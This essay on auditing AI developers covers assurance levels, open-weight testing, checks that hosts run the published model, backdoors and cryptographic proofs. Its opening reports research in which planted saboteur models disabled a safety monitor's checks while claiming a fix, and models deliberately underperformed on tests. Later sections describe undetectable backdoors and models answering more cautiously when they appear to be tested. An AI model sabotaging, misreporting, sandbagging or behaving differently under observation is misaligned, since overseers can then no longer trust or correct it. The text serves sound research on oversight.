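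Audits that combine people with AI agents can work well on easier cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher, given two hours, classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the researcher worked at Anthropic and used the company's own tools, so an outsider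 auditing a secretive model would have a harder job.

Even auditors with extensive access can miss concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute couldn't reliably distinguish harmless models from ones that deliberately underperformed on tests, even after inspecting the models' internals.

### How realistic is a planted fault?

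Planted faults give researchers a known answer to check against, but they may differ from faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that a short burst of training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely and harder to find. Planted faults could also be the harder ones to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning, as they might with a model that chose to underperform.

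The AuditBench agent also knew that each model had something to find. Real auditors don't know this in advance, and they have to avoid accusing harmless models as well as catch harmful ones. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools, but the 58% figure doesn't estimate the chance that an audit would catch a dangerous model.

The fault Marks chose has a real counterpart, since models that flatter their users may have learned to do so from a reward model that scored flattery highly. The experiments are also strong evidence against relying on a single method, because the tools that worked best on one group of models often failed on another.

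### Four levels of assurance

If audits differ this much in what they can detect, a company tells the public very little by announcing that it has "passed an audit." Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Can find glaring problems in one system, but takes most company statements on trust |
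| 2. Moderate | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews with staff | Months at least | Can find sloppiness, selective reporting and broken rules in the areas sampled |
| 3. High | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Can find most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
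| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Can find deliberate deception by a company with ample resources |

The fourth level uses ideas from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think it might be needed if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and each wanted proof that the other was complying.

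Practice was near the bottom of this scale when they wrote in January 2026. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and the best assessments reached level 1. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first level 1 audits. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, but thought the top two levels would take until 2027 even if serious investment began soon.

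Audit costs are likely to be modest for the biggest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A level 1 audit would add well under 1% to the cost of a leading model, but 3% to 6% to the cost of a $10 million model like IBM's, which is a good reason to follow their proposal and focus on the most capable models.

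The word "audit" could still mislead people at level 1. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields wouldn't count such work as an audit. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. Publishing the level should help, but only if customers learn what each level means.

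Someone also has to write detailed standards for auditors to apply. On January 15, 2026, Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, announced a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. AVERI promotes audits and studies how to do them, but doesn't plan to become an auditing firm. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that it will run some pilot projects. He calls an existing standard, which AVERI staff helped write, a "bronze standard" that needs a more ambitious successor. He also discloses that AVERI's donors include an AI insurance company, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others have offered it free use of their models. None of this discredits the proposal, but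 AVERI has an interest in demand for audits growing.

### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor could test a company's public chatbot thoroughly, report accurately that it is safe, and miss the company's most dangerous activity. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company after examining only one part.

Developers run many models at once, including unfinished versions, special versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable audit result for Fable 5 wouldn't necessarily apply to Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's filters. A result can also go out of date quickly, because changing a filter or adding a tool may alter what the model can do even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which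 their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan a burglary but agree, in three separate conversations, to find out when a house is empty, which locks it has and where the nearest police station is. Security can fail in a similar way if a company guards its public service well but leaves the weights poorly protected on an internal server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters.

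Internal use is probably the strongest reason for audits to cover more than released products. A company may use its most capable model for months before the public hears of it, or never release it at all. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products, for example, wouldn't have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Employees may also give an internal model access to the company's code and computers, so its mistakes matter more than those of a chatbot in a browser window.

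To find undisclosed models, auditors need to look at more than software. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a company has enough chips for three large training runs but describes only two, the auditors should ask what the remaining chips were used for. Interviews can show whether safety staff had the power to delay a launch or could only object in writing. In lower-level audits, auditors will mostly have to trust the company's account of its computing power, because checking it independently is technically difficult.

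## Does open release make a developer accountable?

Auditors of a closed model can usually see only what the company lets them see. Nobody needs Moonshot's consent to test Kimi K3, and some supporters of open release conclude that publishing a model is enough to make its developer accountable. Their argument has five premises:

1. Anyone can examine the released model.
2. The model they examine is the one people use.
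3. Examination reveals the faults that matter.
4. Enough capable people will look.
5. Someone answers for what they find.

The argument depends on what outsiders can discover for themselves and what happens when they do. It doesn't require developers to be forthcoming. As the transparency index showed, open developers can be as secretive about their conduct as closed ones.

### Testing without permission

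Open weights have helped government testers. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. CAISI reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it downloaded the weights of the GLM and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers.

CAISI used versions of the closed American models that the public can't get, with the service's filters switched off, to measure the models' full abilities. A closed developer that dislikes CAISI's findings could refuse to supply such a version next time, whereas DeepSeek can't take back the weights it has released.

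The test of Kimi K3 shows how testing can be limited before a model's weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They say that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

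| Model | Tester and date | Selected findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, September 2025 | Complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models; agents built on it were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English |
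| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Trailed the leading American models by about eight months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Resisted every publicly known hijacking attack, but never refused to help develop software exploits |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case of an outsider correcting a developer's account. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 74% to Opus 4.6's 79% on a public programming benchmark, but 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. DeepSeek had chosen which results to publish, whereas CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance. V4 also did worse on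 a public hacking benchmark, so the gap isn't entirely due to private tests.

CAISI has an interest in what its evaluations find. When it published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Open weights partly remedy this kind of bias, because a laboratory in Beijing or Berlin can download the same files and repeat the public tests, though it can't repeat PortBench without the questions.

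Most of the findings in the table needed only black-box access, which a tester could also get through a company's service. CAISI didn't test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusal training removed, though it warned that people who run the model from its weights can remove that training. Its results on safeguards therefore show how easily someone can misuse the model by prompting alone, and a determined person could do more.

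The first premise still holds, because outsiders can examine a released model for as long as they like, and the developer can't choose their questions or end the test.

### Is the service running the released model?

Most people never run the weights themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smallest setup recommended for running Kimi K2, an earlier and smaller model than K3, on long documents has 16 specialised chips. Businesses therefore tend to rent access from hosting companies, which download the weights and sell answers by the token.

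A host can cut its costs by quantizing the weights (storing each number less precisely) or by answering some questions with a cheaper model. The customer sees only the name on the price list and the model's output.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised an inexpensive way to check whether a commercial service was running the same model that Meta had published. They sent the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the published model, then compared the answers. Models usually vary their answers to the same prompt, so a single mismatch doesn't show that the models differ. The researchers therefore measured whether answers from the two sources resembled each other less than answers from the same source did.

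Let *A* be the average similarity between two answers from the published weights, *B* the average similarity between two answers from the service, and *C* the average similarity when one answer comes from each. Similarity here is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. The distance between the two sources is:

distance = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

If the service runs the published model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose *A* is 0.30, *B* is 0.34 and *C* is 0.28. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.56 = 0.08. To check whether chance could explain that, one can repeatedly pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 1% of these random splits give a distance of 0.08 or more, the service probably isn't producing the same range of answers as the published model.

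In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each running one of four Llama models from Meta. They compared each service with the published weights at two common levels of precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 services, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's, but none from Microsoft's Azure or Together AI. Some differences were as large as if the company had substituted a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could alter the answers.

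Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The team disclosed this in the paper and said that none of the companies saw the results before publication. Readers can also check the results by rerunning the audits, because the team published its code and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A different range of answers isn't necessarily worse. On programming questions, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how far a service's answers differed from those of the released weights and how much its accuracy differed. *DiFR* (2025) also reports large differences, in a later check of five public services running a small Llama model. According to the paper, some may come from harmless choices, such as a different way of splitting text into tokens, and others from heavy quantization.

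A dishonest host could also evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined a host that sends only some requests to a substitute model. When a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the test flagged the host about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. Wu and colleagues describe a more deliberate fraud, in which a host recognises an auditor's questions and sends only those to the real model. A fixed list of test questions cannot detect this once the host knows the list.

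Moonshot AI has the same problem with its own models. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says it traced many complaints about poor test scores to incorrect settings. It then compared outside hosts with its own service and found widespread differences in performance. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it gains if customers distrust other hosts. Still, it released the tools it uses to check hosts, and it gives them early access to new models so they can find errors before customers do.

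Customers of closed models face substitution too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that a reseller advertising OpenAI's GPT-5 at the official price gave answers that matched the pattern of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A customer could compare the reseller's answers with those from OpenAI's own service. But no outsider has a copy of GPT-5 to check OpenAI's service against, so OpenAI's customers have to trust that the company runs the model it tested. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without the provider's cooperation.

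Open weights don't guarantee that people use the model that outsiders examined, but they make it possible to check. The check also has to cover the developer's own service. CAISI didn't test the services that DeepSeek and Z.ai run, and warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards, which a company can change with filters and a system prompt.

### The Llama 4 that people voted for

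Sometimes a developer promotes one model and releases another. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and promoted it with a high score that a different model had earned on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, which showed that the customised model gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. It also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

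Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta didn't say that the score belonged to a model nobody could download. Yann LeCun later said, while leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 benchmark "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

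Releasing the weights helped expose the problem, because LMArena could test the released version of Maverick and publish its rank. If Meta had kept both versions private, LMArena would have needed its cooperation to compare them. But no one could tell from the weights how many other versions Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on LMArena's main leaderboard and another 16 on its leaderboard for images.

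Private testing on that scale can mislead readers even if nobody customises anything. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good models, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. On average, the top score will be about 20 points above that model's true level. If the company publishes only that score, readers will mistake the luck for quality. To correct for it, they would need to know about the other 26 entries, which a release of that model's weights doesn't include.

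### Faults that examination can miss

Examination reveals some important faults. A business choosing a model for its email assistant would want to know that DeepSeek's was 12 times as likely to obey a malicious message. Testing the weights can also show where a fault lies. DeepSeek's models avoid some subjects that are sensitive in China, and a customer of its app might blame a filter on the company's service. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) covers tests on downloaded weights that suggest the cause is in the model itself, in which case anyone who builds on the weights will inherit the problem, wherever they run them.

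A backdoor is a deliberately hidden fault that changes a model's behavior only when an input contains a secret signal. For example, a backdoored spam filter might block fraudulent emails as well as any other filter but let through every message that contains the signal. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the signal by chance.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Their idea of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. Let *T* be any test that a computer can finish in a reasonable time. The backdoor is undetectable if:

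|Pr[*T* passes a clean model] − Pr[*T* passes a backdoored model]| ≤ *ε*

Whoever plants the backdoor can make the number *ε* extremely small, much as they could make a code harder to break by using a longer key. If 99% of clean models pass a test, almost exactly 99% of backdoored ones will then pass too, so an examiner learns nothing from a pass about whether a model has a backdoor.

They proved two results of this kind, which differ in what the examiner can see. The first applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam), but covers only examiners with black-box access. Someone who has the weights might still find the backdoor. The second holds even if the examiner has the architecture, the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple learning methods, in which random numbers fix most of the model and training adjusts the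 rest.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, the same kind of assumption that much of modern cryptography relies on. They also assume that whoever trained the model wanted to deceive its users. In the second case, the deceiver can follow an agreed training method on agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Publishing the code and data, as the OLMo team did, would therefore not by itself rule out such a backdoor. The developer would also have to show that it hadn't chosen the random numbers, perhaps by taking them from an outside source.

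The theorem doesn't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor in a modern language model from people who have its weights. Training changes almost every number in a language model, which it doesn't do in the methods the second result covers. The theorem also doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. Even without finding a backdoor, a defender may be able to disable it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and other researchers on removing backdoors without detecting them.

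The theorem does refute the general claim that a complete view of a model must reveal what is wrong with it. Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar lesson for people who pay someone else to train a model. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't help, because a closed developer could plant a backdoor just as easily and outsiders would have fewer ways to look for it.

For current language models, the practical evidence is probably more worrying than the theorem. The faults planted in the AuditBench experiments had no cryptographic protection, yet the AI agent missed many of them, even with tools for reading the models' internals. Examining the weights also would not reveal faults in the company's conduct, such as a safety test it ran and never reported.

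### How many people will look?

The history of open-source software only partly supports the programmers' saying that with enough eyes, all bugs are shallow. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, sat in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Much of the internet relied on that code, but few people had a reason to read the lines containing the flaw.

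AI weights are harder to inspect than code, and running them takes expensive equipment. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 is one of the largest open-weight models ever released. Its files total about 1.6 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200, a chip that CAISI uses, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a tester needs at least 12 of them to hold the weights, and more to process text.

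Testers without their own chips can rent them. Moonshot says its full set of checks on a host took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or about 240 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price the OLMo team assumed, that would cost about $480, which a university department or a newspaper could afford. Retraining such a model to see what abilities it has but refuses to use costs much more, and so does paying someone who knows how to do it.

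In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West object that people wrongly apply ideas from open-source software to AI. A volunteer with a laptop can rebuild and improve many ordinary programs, but large AI models depend on computing power, data and labour that a few companies control. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone doesn't change this, though they accept that the most open releases allow some oversight and experimentation.

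Their argument is a stronger objection to the hope that open release will let anyone compete with the largest companies than to the hope that it will let people check them. Checking a model takes far less computing power than training one. Gao's three-person team found undisclosed differences at some of the industry's biggest companies for less than a dollar per audit. One competent group that publishes its method can do more to check a model than thousands of casual users.

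The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, is too big for most people to run on their own equipment, and its size limited even these researchers. They compared the companies hosting it with one another instead of with Meta's weights, so they would have missed any change that every host had made in the same way.

Open models also receive uneven attention. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most people who download a model plan to use it, not search it for faults. CAISI evaluates Chinese models partly because of an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan. No comparable instruction covers the thousands of modified models that hobbyists and small companies publish.

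Researchers also study some subjects much more than others. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of the security of AI services. About 44% concerned whether a model follows its rules, for instance by resisting jailbreaks. Only 13% concerned accountability, availability and cost, or whether customers get the service they pay for. They chose the studies partly by hand, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field. Still, the shares suggest that a fault in a neglected area could go unnoticed for a long time.

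The "many eyes" premise is therefore plausible for a famous model with a fault that is easy to test for, but much weaker for an obscure variant or a fault that takes months of skilled work to find.

### Who answers for what they find?

If a tester finds a serious fault in a closed model, its developer can correct the service for everyone or shut it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's letter.

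Nobody can fully withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks built to test hacking ability. Moonshot published the model's weights in November. If officials decided that it was too dangerous, they could press Hugging Face to remove the files and forbid companies to host them, but they couldn't delete the copies that people already have.

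A corrected version doesn't solve this, because users have to choose to install it. By the time CAISI published its findings about jailbreaks and hijacking in September 2025, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Some users will have switched to newer models since then, but others may still be running the old ones inside products whose customers have never heard of DeepSeek.

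A developer can't withdraw the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. This protects testers from a vindictive developer, but it also means that faulty and dangerous copies stay in use. The decision to release a model is therefore especially important, and a forum can hold the developer responsible for that decision even if it can't undo it. The forum could ask which tests the developer ran, what they found, and whether the developer expected people to remove the safeguards. The weights don't contain the answers, so the forum would need the power to demand records.

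Open release also adds to the problem of many hands, because anyone from "bedroom tinkerers to large global firms" can adapt the weights, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot that recommended ten times the correct dose ran on an open-weight model that a hobbyist had fine-tuned to be less cautious and a hosting company had then quantized. The original developer may not know of the hobbyist, the hosting company, or the pharmacy.

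Open weights can help an investigator trace the error. The investigator could put the patient's question to the original model 1,000 times, then to the hobbyist's version, the host's version and the complete chatbot. If the dangerous dose first appears after quantization, the host would need to account for it. But the investigator needs a copy of every version. The original is public, while the host may have replaced its version the following week without telling anyone.

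Even a clear finding doesn't oblige anyone to respond. CAISI can publish its results about DeepSeek, and customers may switch to another developer, but DeepSeek has no duty to explain to CAISI why its model was so easy to hijack, as Bovens's definition requires. Nine months later, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better, but a different company made it, and nothing in CAISI's report suggests that the earlier criticism led to the improvement.

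LMArena had slightly more power over Meta, because Meta wanted a high rank on its leaderboard. LMArena criticised the company publicly, changed its own rules and published the rank of the model Meta had released. The open weights supplied the evidence, but this mild form of accountability came from LMArena's control of the leaderboard.

### X's code and the European fine

The social network X is a test of whether publishing part of a system satisfies a regulator. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, the company published much of the code that chooses which posts people see, but not the trained models' weights or the training data. Outsiders could read some of its rules for ranking posts, which few competitors allowed.

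On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users about who had been verified, and that the platform's public record of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The third breach was that researchers could no longer get the platform's data independently and faced many obstacles in X's application procedures, according to European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission concluded that this had undermined research into several risks to the public.

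Published code can't replace data about what happened on a platform. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a false post about a polling station's opening hours reached more people than the correction did. She might learn from the code that the system favours posts with many replies, but she also needs to know how many people replied to each post and how many saw it, and those numbers change every minute.

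X's release was only partial, and a recommendation system differs from a chatbot whose weights anyone can run, so the case doesn't show that a full open-weight release would do as little for accountability. The Commission also didn't fine X over its code. But the case is an unusually clear example of the difference between publication and accountability, because X had published code voluntarily and still failed to provide evidence that the law required.

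The Commission had powers that a reader of X's code lacked, and X's decision to publish the code did not create them. The Commission investigated X, judged its conduct against a legal standard and imposed a penalty. It then gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the advertising record and the researchers' access.

Only the first of the five premises holds for every open-weight release. The host determines whether people use the model that outsiders examined, though public weights give customers a way to check. Outsiders who examine a model find many faults in its behaviour, but they can miss a hidden one, and they can't examine the company's decisions this way. Enough capable people will probably look at a famous model, though perhaps nobody will look at an obscure one. The last premise holds only if a law, a contract or some other source of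 power gives someone the right to demand an answer. Open release doesn't create that right, though it can give the person who holds it better evidence.

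## Can audits work without publication?

A developer could do the reverse of what X did, keeping its code and weights private while proving particular facts about them to an outsider. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains how to do this for software that makes official decisions, such as whose tax return to examine. It argues that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding the people who run the software to account.

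### Why published code can prove so little

One of their examples is the American diversity visa lottery, which randomly selects people who may apply for a visa. If the State Department published the lottery's code, a losing applicant could see that the program picks winners at random, but she couldn't tell whether officials had used that program or had rerun it until a friend's name came up. Reading the code also has limits, because no general method can work out everything a program will do. In 2011 the department cancelled that year's results because a programming mistake had favoured people who applied in the first two days.

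Kroll and colleagues wanted operators to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they had fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone. An operator can prove this without revealing the rule, which is useful when there is a reason to keep it secret. For example, a tax authority that published how it chooses which returns to audit would help people cheat.

But an agency can apply a bad rule consistently, so someone still has to judge the rule itself. The same limit applies to an AI developer, whose "rule" is a file of weights that nobody can read. The developer may be able to prove which file it used without showing that the file is any good.

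### Committing to a model

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that a company hands over before any dispute arises. To commit to a model, a developer takes these steps:

1. It picks a long random number, *r*, and attaches it to the file of weights.
2. It puts the result through a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters: *c* = *H*(weights, *r*).
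3. It publishes *c* somewhere that records the date and that it can't alter later.
4. To open the commitment, it shows an auditor the weights and *r*. The auditor recalculates the string and compares it with *c*.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string under a good hash function. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different string, so the company can't swap in another model and claim it was the original. Outsiders can't learn anything useful about the weights from the string.

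The random number *r* keeps short secrets from being guessed. Suppose a company committed to the word "yes" or "no" to record whether a model had failed a test. Without *r*, anyone could hash both words and see which one matched the commitment.

Committing to a model's weights takes little computation. An ordinary computer can hash Kimi K3's 1.6 terabytes in an hour or two, so computing time gives developers no reason to avoid committing to every model they release.

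### Proving an answer without showing the weights

Opening a commitment means showing the weights to somebody. That may be acceptable for an auditor in a secure room, but no company will do it for every customer who complains. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince a customer that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

Consider a model with only two weights, 3 and 2. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so inputs of 1 and 2 give 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The company wants to prove that 7 is the right output and keep the weights secret. It uses a kind of commitment that preserves arithmetic. For each weight *w*, it picks a random number *r* and calculates

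*C* = 2^*w* × 3^*r*

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. With random numbers of 5 and 7, the two commitments come to 12 and 8. The company publishes them before release.

When a customer disputes the output, the company reveals one more number, *R*. It gets *R* by combining the random numbers in the way the model combined the weights: 5 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 19. The customer then combines the two published commitments using her own inputs as powers, and checks whether

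12^1 × 8^2 and 2^7 × 3^19

leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 9, so the output of 7 is right. If the company had claimed 8, the second expression would have left 18 and the check would have failed.

The customer still doesn't know the weights. Weights of 1 and 3 would also give 7, as would 5 and 1. Everything she has seen fits those pairs equally well. With numbers this small, a cheat could find a false *R* by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find one.

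A language model has billions of weights, and some of its steps are more complicated than adding and multiplying. Proof systems handle this by turning the whole calculation into a set of equations. The company commits to every intermediate result, then answers a few random questions about the equations as a whole. If it has falsified even one step, its answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.

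### A disputed answer

Suppose a city approves a chatbot for questions about housing benefit after an auditor tests it. In June the chatbot tells a woman that she has 90 days to appeal against a decision. The limit is 30 days, and she misses it. The city suspects that the company had quietly replaced the approved model with a cheaper one. The company could clear itself as follows:

1. Before the launch, it publishes a commitment to the weights, and the auditor confirms that the commitment matches the model she tested.
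2. With each answer, the chatbot issues a signed receipt. The receipt contains a commitment to the conversation, the system prompt and the random numbers that the model used to choose its words.
3. After the complaint, the company produces a proof that the committed weights, given that conversation and those random numbers, yield the answer the woman received.
4. The city checks the proof against the published commitment and the woman's receipt.

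Chatbots choose words partly at random, so almost any model could produce almost any sentence. Without the receipt, a company could pick the random numbers afterwards, searching until it found some that gave the answer it wanted.

If the proof succeeds, the company has shown that it didn't swap the model, and also that the approved model gives false legal advice. The proof doesn't establish whether the model is safe, how often it makes this mistake, or whether the auditor's tests were any good. It covers one answer to one customer, and the company could be using a different model for everyone else. A commitment to one model also can't show that the company has no other, more dangerous one.

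Proofs take far more computation than commitments. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof took just under 15 minutes. At these speeds, a company might prove a few disputed answers in court, but it couldn't attach a proof to every reply. Such systems also generally work in whole numbers, so they prove the output of a slightly rounded copy of the model.

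### Running a secret test on a private model

For most audits, supervised access is simpler. A company can have an auditor work in a clean room, on a computer with no outside connection, and check her notes before she leaves. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list clean rooms among three ways to protect sensitive material. The other two are tiered access, which opens the most sensitive records to the fewest people, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can view material. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions have a drawback, since access to technical information makes an audit better as well as riskier.

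Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could read some records on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. The second idea needs care, because Anthropic's automated auditor lost its evidence against two of the saboteurs when summarising.

Supervision protects the company's secrets but not the auditor's. If the company can watch the test, it can train its next model on the questions. Secure hardware can keep both sides' secrets by running the test in a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read:

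1. The company and the auditor agree on a short program that will put the questions to the model and count the results. Both can read it.
2. The chip loads the program into its sealed area and signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes the program's hash.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The company then sends its encrypted weights, the auditor sends her encrypted questions, and each releases its key only to the sealed area.
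4. The program runs the test, releases only the agreed result, such as "refused 188 of 200 requests", and erases the rest.

The company might still load a tamer model than the one it sells. To prevent this, the program can also hash the weights and report whether they match the commitment the company published at launch.

Researchers have built working versions. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge ran standard tests on a Llama 3.1 model inside such hardware. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found that NVIDIA's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text in their secure mode. That overhead is far smaller than that of a zero-knowledge proof.

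In exchange, everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025, another group of researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, and anyone with those keys can forge attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has when the test runs in its own data centre. A neutral data centre would be safer, but the developer would have to agree to send its weights there.

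Even if an auditor hides her questions from the company, the model can still pick up signs that it is being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously to users who appeared to work for AI companies. An auditor working inside a company might therefore want her questions to look as if they came from someone outside it.

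### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Cryptography and secure chips can verify calculations but can't establish whether a manager ignored a warning. An auditor has to read the records and talk to the staff to find that out, and the public has to rely on what the auditor reports.

The best evidence on when to rely on audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to get an annual emissions audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

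The experimenters randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

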